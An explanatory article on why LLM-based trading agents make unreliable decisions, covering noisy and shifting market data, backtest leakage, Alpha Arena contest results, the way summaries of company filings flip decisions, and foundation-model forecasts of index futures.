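# How Bad, Noisy and Changing Data Makes AI Trading Agents Unreliable

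## How AI trading agents use data and how that data can fail

An AI trading agent is a program that reads market information and decides what to buy, sell or hold. Most trading agents in current research run on a large language model, a system that learns from very large amounts of text and responds to a written input, called the prompt, with written output. Researchers have built such agents since about 2023, and Robinhood, a large US brokerage, began offering them to millions of customers in autumn 2026. Roberts (2026) reported in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that users can choose between models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Customers approve each order by default, but according to PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026), they will soon be able to let an agent trade on its own from a separate account.

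A trading agent bases its decisions on prices, news, company filings, economic statistics and its own account records. Most price movement carries no information about the future, and patterns that held last year may not hold this year. Some figures are wrong, missing or out of date. The agent usually produces an order anyway, and nothing in the order shows that the data was bad.

### The decision cycle

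*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes one cycle in enough detail to follow each step. Beta is the return from holding the market, and alpha is the return beyond that. The paper reports a backtest, a test of a trading strategy on past data, of six models. They ranged from a small Llama model to mid-size commercial ones such as GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and all were weaker than the best models of late 2026.

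After the close of every fifth trading day, the program fetches prices for 56 large US companies and up to three headlines per company from the last 72 hours. For 2026, the news feed also includes company filings to the US securities regulator. The program then adds the share of the account held in cash and each position's weight, gain and number of days since purchase. It also computes indicators from the prices, such as a stock's distance from its 200-day average. It puts all of this into one text prompt, along with a label for the general mood of the market, such as "risk-on" or "uncertain".

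The agent then makes a forecast, though some agents leave it unstated. Wang's agents go straight to a list of orders. The agents in *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) must state the probability that a stock will beat its benchmark and the probability that it will trail the benchmark by 5% or more. They then choose a side (long to gain if the price rises, short to gain if it falls, or none) and a size between 0 and 1.

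In Wang's test, an order can buy a stock up to a given share of the account, sell part of a position, or move a position to a target weight. If the agent returns an empty list of orders, it keeps its current positions. The simulator fills orders at the next day's opening price and charges trading costs. The portfolio also stays unchanged when the agent's reply is unreadable, as happened in 4 of 4,394 steps.

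The program then stores the result, and the new positions become part of the next prompt. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) ran this loop on live markets with simulated money for 30 days in April and May 2026. A new round began every four hours, the models requested data through software tools, and the accounts never reset. Some agents also keep notes. In *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026), each agent must update two private text files with its strategy and reasoning before it trades, and the program passes those files on to the next round. Because the agent's past output becomes part of its input, an error in the records can come back in every later cycle.

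In all of these agents the language model makes the decision, but other systems give it a narrower job. *Large Language Model Agent in Financial Trading* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 27 papers, distinguishes the "LLM as a Trader" from the "LLM as an Alpha Miner", which proposes formulas that score each stock. A separate trading system then uses the scores. In a related design, the language model only turns headlines into lists of numbers, and a smaller model combines these with price data to choose the trades.

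This difference affects how bad data spreads. In a system that uses the language model only to extract features, a misleading headline changes a few numbers among many, and developers can test the forecasting model without the text. When the language model makes the trading decisions, any line of the prompt can influence what the agent buys, how much, and whether it trades at all. In the narrower role, the language model does not always improve forecasts. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which accuracy stayed the same or improved after the language model was removed from several forecasting systems.

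### Noise

Noise is movement in the data that carries no information about what will happen next. Share prices are very noisy, partly because traders who notice a predictable rise buy at once, which pushes the price up until no predictable rise is left.

In *Forecast Collapse in Time-Series Foundation Models*, Wan, Ma and colleagues (2026) compared forecasts of trading volume and price returns using hourly records of 1,000 US stocks from 2015 to early 2026. They trained a small neural network to forecast the next hour from the last 96 hours of a stock's history. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes across the stocks was 0.530 for changes in volume and 0.046 for returns. The return forecasts were also almost flat, with about 3% of the spread of the real returns. This is close to the right result, because a model that minimises squared error should stay near the average when it can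 predict very little. But part of the gap between volume and returns came from the training goal. When the researchers also rewarded the network for ranking the stocks correctly, the correlation for returns rose to 0.126.

News can also be noise. In Wang's test, all five models that traded more than a few times were more likely to buy a stock when its news score was high, but the score had a rank correlation of only 0.004 with the stock's market-relative return over the next five days.

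### Nonstationarity, input shift and concept drift

Nonstationarity means that the statistical behaviour of data changes over time, so patterns learned from the past may stop holding. Wang tested a simple rule, buying after positive headlines, in three different US stock market regimes, which are periods when the market behaves in roughly one way. The rule made 23.4% during the crash and rebound of 2020, lost 16.3% during the long fall of 2022 as interest rates rose, and made 2.0% in the mostly rising market of January to November 2026. Much of the swing came from the market itself, since a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index gained 17.2%, lost 18.6% and gained 12.1% over the same periods. A developer who had looked only at 2020 could easily have attributed the market's gain to the headlines.

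*Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* (Raman, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) lists market structure, institutional constraints and participants' behaviour among the reasons markets change. It adds that people respond to the models that others deploy, so a relationship learned under one trading policy may fail under another.

In an input shift, the distribution of a model's inputs, P(*x*), changes, but the link between those inputs and the outcome, P(*y* | *x*), stays the same. In concept drift, that link changes, which can happen while the inputs look normal.

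An input shift occurs when an agent receives data outside the range it was tuned on. For example, developers might tune an agent during calm months, before a crash sends the main index of market volatility to three times its highest level in those months. High volatility today may still mean large price swings tomorrow, as it did before. Concept drift occurs when the same kind of data starts to have a different effect on the market. Weak employment figures, for instance, might lift share prices while investors expect lower interest rates, then push prices down when investors begin to fear a recession.

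An input check can flag the volatility reading on the day it arrives, but not the employment headline, because nothing about the headline is unusual. Only later returns can reveal the change, and they are mostly noise. Raman and colleagues similarly note that drift-detection methods can flag a change in the data without establishing whether it is noise, a temporary regime or something lasting. An agent may then discard relationships that still hold if it adapts quickly, or keep obsolete ones if it adapts slowly.

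### Inconsistent data and the missing inflation figure

Inconsistent data are inputs that contradict each other or the facts, such as errors, stale or revised figures, sources that disagree, and wrong account records. The US consumer price index for October 2025 is a well-documented case. The index is the country's best-known measure of inflation, and the government's Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it from prices its staff collect every month.

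The federal government shut down from 1 October to 12 November 2025. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect any survey prices for October and never issued a Consumer Price Index report for that month, according to its *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index*. Bloomberg Government's *BLS Axes October CPI Report, Sets Dec. 18 for November Data* (2025) dates the cancellation to 21 November. The agency's tables and data feed now show a dash for October in most series.

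A dash is visible, although a program that expects a number could crash or treat the gap as zero. The other consequence was harder to notice. The agency needed October values to calculate November's index, so it carried prices forward from September and rents from April 2025, when staff had last surveyed the same group of homes. The calculation therefore treated rents as unchanged in October.

In *Counterfactual imputation approaches for the housing component of the October 2025 CPI* (2026), Mark Bowman and Craig Brown of the Bureau of Labor Statistics compared the published rent index with four alternatives that filled the gap differently. Published annual rent inflation fell from 3.40% in September to 2.96% in November. Under the alternatives, November's rate was between 3.21% and 3.50%. The difference lasted until April 2026, when staff surveyed the same group of homes again and the published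 index caught up. It rose 0.49% that month, while the alternatives imply anything from a 0.26% rise to a very slight fall. An agent with only the official series would have found rent inflation slowing in the autumn and speeding up in April, and about half or more of each movement came from the copied rents.

### Point-in-time data and leakage

Official figures also change after publication. On 11 February 2026, Reuters reported that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had cut its figure for US job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The agency makes such corrections every year, when it compares its monthly estimates with a fuller count of employment. According to the agency's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)*, the average correction over the last ten years was 0.2% of total employment, or roughly 300,000 jobs, which is more than the corrected growth for all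 of 2025.

A backtest therefore needs point-in-time data, which means figures as they were known on the day of the decision. An agent trading on 10 February 2026 should receive 584,000, the number investors had. If the test uses a current database, the agent receives 181,000, which nobody outside the agency knew that day. Information from after the decision date then reaches the model, which is called leakage.

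Many backtests leak news in the same way, because they match headlines to prices by calendar date. A headline from 16:05 is then paired with the 16:00 closing price, and the simulated trader buys at a price set before the news came out. Wang tested a rule that buys a stock for one day after a headline reports better results than expected or a raised outlook, and sells short after worse results or a lowered outlook. With date matching, the rule earned 0.32% per trade on 2026 data. When Wang made each headline available to the rule only from its minute of publication and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.067% per trade. The whole difference came from 178 headlines that appeared after the close.

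The language-model agents gained nothing from the same mistake in the news feed. Their returns averaged 1.4 percentage points lower with calendar-date headlines, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Their orders still filled at the next opening price, which already reflected the evening's news.

Language models bring a second kind of leakage, because their training text may describe the test period. Xu and colleagues call this parametric leakage, to distinguish it from feature leakage, which comes from late figures and headlines. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any market data. The rank correlation between its answers and the real moves was 0.69. For windows after the model's training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, with an uncertainty range that included zero. A good result from this model on 2022 data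 may therefore come from recall of what happened that year.

The choice of companies can also leak future information into a test. The 56 stocks in Wang's test are today's large companies, and holding equal amounts of all of them returned 40.1% in 2020, against 17.2% for the S&P 500 fund. No investor in January 2020 could have drawn up that list. Many studies do not report controls for such errors. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) examined 80 trading systems that researchers had tested by letting them trade. Only 50 of the studies reported splitting their data in time order, 48 reported controlling for companies that had since disappeared, and 47 reported trading costs.

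### Measuring forecasts and trades

The same few measures recur across studies of trading agents.

| Measure | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Return | Change in the value of the account, divided by its starting value | $100,000 grows to $108,000: 8% |
| Sharpe ratio | Average return above the risk-free rate, divided by the volatility (standard deviation) of returns | 8% a year, with Treasury bills at 4% and volatility of 16%: 0.25 |
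| Maximum drawdown | Largest fall of a portfolio from a peak to a later low, as a share of the peak | $120,000 falls to $90,000: 25% |
| Information coefficient | Correlation between forecast and realised returns, usually across many stocks at one time; RankIC is the same correlation on ranks | 0 for guessing, 1 for a perfect forecast |
| Calibration | Agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen | Of 100 events with a stated probability of 60%, about 60 happen |

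Return is the easiest measure to understand but the least informative about skill. Across Wang's 91 runs, exposure to the market and to broad styles such as growth stocks accounted for 78% of the return in the median run, and no run showed a statistically significant alpha. Chance also affects return. Two runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

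The Sharpe ratio has a similar problem over short periods. For the runs on Wang's leaderboard, the 95% interval around the ratio was typically 3.9 units wide, so a strategy with a measured ratio of 1 could easily be a losing one. Most early research used short tests. Ding and colleagues found a median backtest length of 1.3 years, compared with two decades in the later benchmark FINSABER.

The information coefficient scores every forecast, whether or not the agent trades on it, so it uses more of the evidence, but it is still an estimate. Zhang, Guo and Cao (2020), in *Information Coefficient as a Performance Measure of Stock Selection Models*, simulated forecasts with a known coefficient and then tried to recover it. The relative error was largest when the number of stocks was small and the true value was close to zero, as it nearly always is for stock returns.

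Calibration matters for an agent that sizes its positions by its stated confidence, but calibration alone is not enough. A forecaster who gives every stock a 50% chance of rising is close to perfectly calibrated, but those forecasts don't help anyone choose between stocks.

Forecast errors also need a benchmark. For short-term prices, the standard one is the no-change forecast, in which the price stays where it is, and it is hard to beat. Pfeffer, Kruijssen and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing the CZAR Loss*, simulated a forecaster that predicted the right direction about 56% of the time, which is very good by market standards. Its average squared error was 1.079, compared with 1.007 for a constant forecast of zero return, so anyone judging by squared error alone would have rejected the skilled forecaster.

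### How noise hides skill and its loss

A good forecast may explain little of the variance in returns. Suppose that forecasts and returns are jointly normal (each follows a bell curve, and so does any weighted sum of the two), with means of zero and a correlation of 0.05. The forecast then explains 0.25% of the variance, which is the square of the correlation, and the other 99.75% is noise.

Wan and colleagues derive how often such a forecast gets the direction right. Rescale both quantities to a standard deviation of 1, and write the return as 0.05 times the forecast plus an independent noise term. On a chart with the forecast on one axis and the noise on the other, the cloud of possible outcomes is perfectly round. The probability of landing in any wedge from the centre is therefore the wedge's angle divided by 360 degrees. The wedge in which forecast and return are both positive has an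 angle of 90 degrees plus arcsin(0.05), or about 92.9 degrees. The wedge in which both are negative is its mirror image. Together they give

hit rate = 1/2 + arcsin(0.05)/π ≈ 51.6%.

The figure is approximate because real returns have more extreme moves than a normal distribution predicts. A hit rate of 51.6% can still be profitable for a trader who makes many trades at low cost.

Telling a forecaster with a 1.6-point advantage from a coin-flipper takes a long time. Over *n* independent calls, a coin-flipper's hit rate has a standard error of 0.5/√*n*, so 1.6 points equals two standard errors when *n* is about 3,950. At one call per trading day, that takes nearly 16 years. Even then, the skilled forecaster has only about a 50% chance of reaching that two-standard-error threshold, because its own results vary too. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 8,000 calls, or some 32 years. Forecasting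 many stocks each day shortens the wait, but by less than the number of stocks suggests, because stocks tend to rise and fall together and the calls are not independent.

The same arithmetic applies when concept drift removes an agent's skill. Suppose the correlation drops from 0.05 to zero overnight. The expected number of correct calls over the next 252 trading days falls from 130 to 126, but chance alone typically moves the count by about 8 in either direction. In roughly a third of such years, a forecaster with no skill would make more correct calls than one that still had it. An owner who watches only the hit rate would therefore have no good reason to switch the agent off.

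Looking at profits does not settle the question any faster. In a typical run of about a year in Wang's test, the standard error of alpha was 7.2 percentage points. An agent would have to beat the return expected from its market and style exposures by about 14 points a year for one year's record to show an advantage. If it lost a smaller advantage, the change would not be clear from its profits.

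## Correct data that agents misread: Alpha Arena and a test on company filings

An agent can make unreliable decisions even with accurate, current data, because it may misread the data. Alpha Arena, a public trading contest organised by the US research lab Nof1, produced some well-documented examples.

In October 2025 Nof1 gave six language models $10,000 each in real money and let them trade without human intervention. This first season of Alpha Arena lasted 17 days and ended on 3 November. The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, DeepSeek v3.1, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4. All six were among the strongest available at the time, but well behind the best models of late 2026.

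The models traded perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. These are contracts with no expiry date whose value follows the price of the coin. Traders can use leverage, which means holding a position worth several times the collateral they put up. At 20 times leverage, the highest the contest allowed, a 5% price move against the position uses up all the collateral.

### What the prompt contained

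Every two to three minutes, Nof1's program sent each model a prompt with market data and the state of its account. The models received no news, could not look anything up, and had no record of their earlier decisions except the details stored with each open position. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* reproduces parts of the prompt that Claude Sonnet 4.5 received at 10:10 New York time on 19 October.

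| Part of the prompt | Content |
|---|---|
| Bitcoin now | Price $107,982.5, just above its 20-period moving average |
| Ten latest bitcoin prices, three minutes apart | From 107,726.5 (oldest) to 107,982.5 (newest) |
| Indicators, ten values each | Moving average; MACD, which compares a fast and a slow moving average; RSI, which compares recent gains with recent losses on a scale from 0 to 100 |
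| Longer view, in four-hour steps | 20-period average 107,854; 50-period average 110,571; volatility, volume, MACD and RSI |
| Futures market | Number of open contracts and the fee that buyers and sellers pay each other |
| Account | Value $10,258.87; available cash $8,308.94; return so far 2.59%; Sharpe ratio 0.018 |
| Open position | 5,164 units of the coin XRP, bought at $2.30 with 8 times leverage, with an exit plan and a stated confidence of 0.62 |

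The prompt covered the other five coins too. Claude replied with an order to buy 0.62 bitcoin at 20 times leverage, a position worth about $67,000, or more than six times the value of the account. It set a profit target of $111,000 and a stop at $106,361. Over the next 15 hours and 44 minutes the program prompted the model 443 times, and each time Claude kept the position. The position closed automatically when the price reached the target, for a gain of roughly $1,800 before fees.

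The reasoning that Nof1 published for this trade contains a small misreading. It describes ether, another of the six coins, as above its "20-day moving average". The two 20-period averages in the prompt's bitcoin data cover one hour and a little over three days, and ether's data presumably had the same layout. The owner could not have spotted this mistake from the order or the account balance.

### The same ten prices read backwards

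Before the season began, Nof1's early prompts listed each price series from newest to oldest and stated this order. Several models still read the series as running from oldest to newest, and so drew the wrong conclusion about the market.

An invented series shows how much depends on the order. Suppose the prompt lists ten prices, three minutes apart, newest first:

101.2, 101.0, 100.9, 100.6, 100.7, 100.5, 100.4, 100.1, 100.2, 100.0

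The price has risen from 100.0 to 101.2, but a model that treats the first number as the oldest calculates a fall of the same size.

| | Correct reading | Backwards reading |
|---|---|---|
| Latest price | 101.2 | 100.0 |
| Change over the series | +1.2% | −1.2% |
| Steps up and down | 7 up, 2 down | 2 up, 7 down |
| Gains as a share of all movement (a simple RSI) | 87.5 | 12.5 |
| Latest price against the ten-price average of 100.56 | Above | Below |

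A trader who follows trends would buy on the correct reading and sell short on the backwards one. If the price then rose another 1.2%, a short position with 20 times leverage would lose about 24% of its collateral. Ordinary data checks would not catch the mistake, because all ten numbers are accurate and their average, highest and lowest values are the same in either direction.

When Nof1 reversed the series to run from oldest to newest, the error disappeared. The lab suspects that the models have a built-in bias toward one format. That is plausible, since most price tables and charts in a model's training data probably run forward in time, and a one-line note has to override that pattern. In the season itself, a line in capital letters gave the order of the data, and the headings of the price series repeated it. The prompt also stated the current price separately, and it matched the last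 number in the list, so a model could have checked the direction.

Nof1 does not report how many models made the error or how often, so its account is good evidence that the problem exists but does not show how common it is.

### Ambiguous words and the models' own plans

The second failure came from early prompts that used "free collateral" and "available cash" interchangeably. The models sometimes guessed the intended meaning and sometimes became indecisive, and their behaviour varied from one call to the next. The problem went away after Nof1 defined the terms.

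Leverage can turn a small difference in meaning into a large difference in position size. Suppose one term includes profits on positions that are still open and the other leaves them out. In the prompt of 19 October, the XRP position showed an unrealised profit of $493. At 20 times leverage, a model that counted this money as available could open a position almost $10,000 larger, nearly the value of the entire account. Nof1 accepts that it caused the ambiguity, but argues that a reliable agent should settle on a clear assumption and proceed.

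Models also had trouble with text they had written. GPT-5 used the phrase "EMA20 reclaim" in an exit plan, meaning roughly that the price climbs back above its 20-period average, and was later unsure how to apply it. A smaller Qwen model, which Nof1 used in trials, bought at 4,463.7 and planned to take its profit at "+0.5% (4,477.47)", although a 0.5% gain would be about 4,486. When the price reached the target, the model noticed that the two figures did not match, hesitated, and kept the position. The account records in these cases were accurate, unlike the falsified ones in the TradeTrap tests described later.

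Agents also have trouble with numbers outside Nof1's prompts. *Agent Trading Arena* (Ma, Du and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated stock market in which language-model agents trade against each other and their orders move the prices. When the agents received correct prices as plain text, they reasoned poorly about them and relied too much on recent values and local patterns. Their numerical reasoning and their trading both improved significantly when they received charts of the data instead.

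### Results of the first season

Two models finished with a profit and four with heavy losses, but the published figures for the four losing models differ between sources. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* lists closing balances that Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, shared. A Chinese-language review, Sina's *把AI大模型放到真实金融交易市场，Alpha Arena的两季实验测试出了什么？* (2026), gives percentage returns.

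| Model | Closing balance (ForkLog) | Return implied by that balance | Return (Sina) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | $12,231 | +22.3% | +22.3% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | $10,489 | +4.9% | +4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | $5,799 | −42.0% | −30.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $5,445 | −45.6% | −56.7% |
| Grok 4 | $4,208 | −57.9% | −45.3% |
| GPT-5 | $4,126 | −58.7% | −62.7% |

The gap may be due to positions that were still open at one of the two counts. Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto* also reports a 63% loss for GPT-5. On either set of figures, the six accounts together lost 28% to 30% of their money.

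Part of the loss came from trading fees. According to Sina, Gemini made 238 trades, while Qwen made 43. Fees had been an even larger problem in the trial runs, where agents took many gains too small to cover them. Nof1 then changed the prompt to encourage fewer, larger positions and told the models to size each position according to their own confidence.

Each model had to state its confidence with every order, as a number between 0 and 1. In Nof1's analysis, this number appeared unrelated to results. Qwen routinely reported the highest confidence and finished first, while GPT-5 reported the lowest and finished last, but six accounts in a single season are too few to show whether confidence and results are linked.

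The standings also don't show that Qwen could trade well. In *Zero alpha* (2025), a blogger simulated a trader who bought and sold the same six coins at random, with similar leverage and a similar number of trades. Around 27 October, when Qwen and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money, the random trader did as well as the leading model in about 10% of simulations. If all six entrants in the contest had been independent random traders, each with a 10% chance of such a result, the chance that at least one would achieve it is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. That figure is only approximate, because the six accounts held the same few coins and so were not independent.

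The market then turned and the gains mostly disappeared. The blogger compared the final balances with the simulated ones and concluded that none of the models had done better than random trading. This is a rough comparison by one person, and 17 days of highly leveraged trading would have hidden any modest skill. Even so, the comparison rules out treating the ranking as a measure of ability.

The season's losses are also weak evidence that the models misread their data. Nof1 had corrected the order of the prices and the ambiguous terms before the contest began. Ten prices at three-minute intervals probably contain very little information about the next few hours, so a model that read every number correctly could easily have lost money.

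### Later seasons

Nof1 held a second contest, Season 1.5, from 20 November 2025 to early December. It had eight models and switched to US stocks, according to ForkLog's *New Season of AI Trading Tournament Kicks Off* (2025). The agents now received news and had a memory, and they traded tokens that follow the share prices of technology companies such as Nvidia and Tesla. Each model had $10,000 in each of four separate competitions, which produced 32 results. One was a baseline, one enforced strict limits on losses, one showed each model how its rivals were doing, and one allowed maximum leverage.

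More information and newer models did not make trading profitable. According to a 2026 Bloomberg report carried by ThinkAdvisor, only six of 32 results were profitable, and the portfolio as a whole lost about a third of its capital. Models given identical instructions also traded very differently. In the contest with visible rivals, Grok 4.20 made 158 trades and Qwen made 1,418. Grok earned 34.6% in that contest, the best result of the season, and 12.1% across all four contests, according to Sina. Qwen traded far more often than in Season 1, which it won with 43 trades.

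The market, the prompt and the model versions all changed between seasons, so comparing the seasons does not show which change caused the difference. Still, a developer who had chosen Qwen for its patience in October would have been badly surprised in November. Sina reports that, according to one of Nof1's main internal findings, minor rewording of a prompt also sharply shifts how often a model trades, whether it prefers to buy or sell short, and how large its positions are.

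Azhang told Bloomberg that language models are good at research and at choosing tools, but bad at weighing the many things that move a stock, such as analyst ratings, trades by company insiders and shifts in mood. Unlike a model that reads a list backwards, a model with this weakness may interpret every input correctly and still combine them badly. Results from other contests are similar. The blog Flat Circle tracked 11 of them, and the median model made money in only two. Bloomberg also reported that most of these experiments are too short and noisy for firm conclusions. Season 2 of Alpha Arena, in which models will be able to search the web and take several steps before deciding, had not started by late November 2026.

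### Summaries that change the decision

Company filings pose a different problem because they are long. Developers often have one model summarize a document and another make the decision from the summary. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested whether summarizing changes the decision.

The study used the management discussion, in which executives explain the company's results, from 300 quarterly reports by large US companies in the S&P 100. The reports covered the first three quarters of fiscal 2025. The study also used 297 transcripts of earnings calls, in which executives present the results and answer analysts' questions. In the basic test, a model had to reduce each document to exactly 20 bullet points with one fact in each. GPT-5.4-mini's summaries were about 4% as long as the filings.

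A second model then received either the full document or the summary. Using only that text, and no outside knowledge of the company or its share price, it had to give probabilities for three outcomes in the next quarter: a loss of more than 5% (bear), a gain of more than 5% (bull), or anything in between (neutral). These correspond roughly to sell, buy and hold. The researchers averaged three runs for each text and took the outcome with the highest probability as the decision. They counted a flip when the summary and the full document led to different decisions.

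A modest change in the probabilities can flip a decision. If the full text gives 20% bear, 45% neutral and 35% bull, and the summary gives 10%, 40% and 50%, the decision moves from hold to buy. The researchers measure the shift as half the sum of the absolute changes, which here is (0.10 + 0.05 + 0.15)/2 = 0.15. This is very close to the average shift of 0.153 for the filings that GPT-5.4-mini summarised.

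### The rerun rate

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an agent's decision can flip even when the text stays the same. To measure how often this happens before blaming the summary for a flip, Lee and colleagues had the deciding model read the full document again and counted how often its decision changed. This rerun rate measures decision noise, the variation in an agent's decisions that its data does not cause.

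In the first version of the experiment, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite made all the decisions. Its rerun rate was 11.0% for filings and 8.8% for earnings calls. When summaries by GPT-5.4-mini replaced the full text, 33.0% of the decisions on filings and 23.9% of those on calls changed.

Out of 100 filings, 33 decisions changed after summarising, but about 11 would have changed anyway, so summarising added about 22. Someone who skipped the rerun would have overstated the effect by half. The subtraction is approximate because a borderline decision could have flipped for either reason.

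The rate at which decisions change on a rerun is also a problem by itself. If an agent makes decisions on 20 stocks and each decision has an 11% chance of changing on a second reading, about two will change on average. If the changes are independent, the chance of getting the same 20 decisions twice is 0.89²⁰, or slightly under 10%. An owner who tests a new prompt by running the agent once with the old one and once with the new one could easily mistake this noise for an improvement.

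The 11% rerun rate measures how consistent the decisions were, not how often they were wrong, although the investment writer Klement (2026), in *Flippin' heck*, compares it with the share of wrong answers in Google's AI-generated search summaries and describes both as hallucination. Two different decisions on the same filing may both be defensible, especially when the evidence is mixed. A model that answered "neutral" every time would have a rerun rate of zero but be useless. Lee and colleagues did not compare the decisions with what the shares did next, so their experiment cannot show how much money the flips would have cost.

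### How much each summary added

A later version of the experiment added Claude Haiku 4.5 as a second decision-making model and averaged the two models' results. The table gives the share of decisions that changed, before and after subtracting the rerun rate.

| What the deciding model read | Filings: changed | Filings: beyond rerun | Calls: changed | Calls: beyond rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full text again | 7.0% | – | 5.7% | – |
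| Plain summary by GPT-5.4-mini | 31.5% | 24.5 | 24.9% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, told to keep the context of each fact | 21.2% | 14.2 | 22.1% | 16.4 |
| Summaries by GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, merged | 25.6% | 18.6 | 21.7% | 16.0 |
| The better supported of two summaries, after checks against the source | 19.5% | 12.5 | 19.9% | 14.2 |
| Text shortened by LLMLingua, a program that deletes less informative words | 49.8% | 42.8 | 59.7% | 54.0 |

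The researchers tested plain summaries by four models, one each from the GPT, Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek families. For both kinds of document, decisions flipped more than twice as often with each model's summaries as in the rerun. According to Klement, the flip rates ranged from about one in four to one in three.

The four models did not fail on the same documents. On average, the summaries from any two of them led to the same decision only about 75% of the time. Some models' summaries pushed decisions on particular companies towards buying and others towards selling. So replacing the summarising model can change an agent's trades even if the documents and the deciding model stay the same.

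A low rerun rate does not protect an agent from a poor summary. On filings, Gemini's rerun rate was 11.0% and the average for the two deciding models was 7.0%, so Claude's must have been about 3%. By the same arithmetic, GPT-5.4-mini's summaries changed about 30% of Claude's decisions. That is about 27 points above Claude's rerun rate, compared with 22 points for Gemini, so the summaries affected Claude at least as much even though it was much steadier when it read the same text twice.

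### What the summaries left out

The summaries could change a decision without containing false statements. Lee and colleagues broke each document into individual facts and labelled each one as a headline result, boilerplate or context, meaning the comparisons, caveats and offsetting facts that help a reader interpret a result. Context made up 25% of the facts in the filings but only 9% of those in the plain summaries. Earnings calls are shorter than filings, so their 20-point summaries kept more of the context.

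For example, management at the defence company Lockheed Martin said on a call that it could not yet quantify the opportunity from Golden Dome, a US missile-defence project. It also warned that older programmes could still have problems despite the charges already taken on them. GPT-5.4-mini's summary presented munitions and Golden Dome as the main new source of growth and left out the warning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's summary kept both qualifications. Gemini's decision was neutral when it was given the full transcript or DeepSeek's summary, but bullish when it was given GPT-5.4-mini's.

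To test whether missing context caused the flips, the researchers added omitted facts back to summaries that had changed the decision. For filings, restoring the context brought back the original decision in 37% of cases. Adding the same number of boilerplate or random facts did so in 16% to 19%, and some of those reversals were probably decision noise again. For earnings calls, the gap was narrower, at 33% against 19% to 27%. Missing context therefore explains part of the problem, but most flips remained after the researchers restored it.

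The remedies in the table follow from this. Telling the summarizer to keep the comparison or caveat that gives each fact its meaning cut the flips on filings by about a third, with summaries still limited to 20 points. Having an agent check two such summaries against the source and pick the better one helped a little more. In a smaller test, longer summaries of up to 40 points still left the flip rate well above the rerun rate. Even with the best method, nearly 20% of decisions flipped, so it is safer to give the deciding model the full text when it fits into the prompt.

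All of these models were small and cheap, and a commenter on Klement's article pointed out that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was seven months old in October 2026. Stronger models may well write better summaries and give steadier answers. But a 20-point limit forces any model to leave out most of a long filing, and developers can cheaply repeat the rerun test with every new model.

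## Forecasting from mostly random prices: a test on index futures

Even an agent that reads every price correctly may find almost nothing in those prices that predicts the next one. Developers can pass the forecasting to a specialised model. The newest kind is the time-series foundation model, a neural network trained on a very large number of data series, such as electricity use, road traffic and retail sales. Given the recent history of a new series, it forecasts the next values without further training, which researchers call zero-shot forecasting.

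Some of these networks borrow their design from language models. Chronos, from Amazon, divides each value in the history by the average size of the values and sorts the results into numbered bins. It then predicts the next bin number from the sequence so far, much as a language model predicts the next word. TimesFM, from Google, keeps the values as they are, groups neighbouring ones into blocks and outputs the next block. A trading agent that can request data through software tools can call such a model in the same way. It sends the last few hundred prices and receives a forecast, which is added to its prompt.

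Zero-shot foundation models forecast general data well. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares GIFT-Eval results, and the three such models it lists all had lower average errors than every older statistical or neural method listed. But most GIFT-Eval series are far more predictable than market returns. Wan and colleagues fitted a set of simple models to the 97 GIFT-Eval tasks, and the models explained 56% of the variance in the median task, against 0.44% for their hourly stock returns.

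### The set-up of the futures test

In *Do Time-Series Foundation Models Forecast Index-Futures Returns?*, Upadhyay (2026) tested whether the success carries over to the E-mini futures on the Nasdaq-100 and S&P 500 share indexes, two of the most heavily traded contracts in the world. The five main models were Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5, Moirai 2.0 and TiRex. Each received the last 400 one-minute records and forecast the price change over the next 5, 30, 60 or 120 minutes. Upadhyay tested a sixth model, Kronos, separately because it can read only complete records of prices and volume.

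Upadhyay preregistered the study, fixing the models, measures and pass marks before seeing the test results. The main test set ran from January 2025 to spring 2026 and covered 333 trading days for the Nasdaq contract and 316 for the S&P contract. Upadhyay opened it once, on 4 November 2026, and later that day opened a second set of 39 days from September and October 2026. Some models released during 2025 could have trained on part of the main set. The second set is short, but it is more recent than all of the models.

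The registration is weaker than one with an outside registry because it consists of time-stamped logs on the author's computer, and earlier versions of the plan no longer exist. An AI coding agent checked the results by recalculating the main tables from the saved forecasts and found no critical error.

Since the form of the data might matter, the five models received the same market history in four forms.

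| Input | What the model received | Error ratios in the main test |
|---|---|---|
| Prices | One price per minute | 1.019 to 1.145 |
| Returns | The change from each minute to the next | 1.007 to 2.07 (both kinds of return) |
| Volatility-adjusted returns | Each return divided by the recent typical size of returns | As above |
| Volume clock | One value each time a set number of contracts had traded | 1.07 to 139 |

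The error ratio compares the model with the no-change forecast. If *y* is the actual return and *f* the forecast, then

error ratio = Σ|*y* − *f*| / Σ|*y*|.

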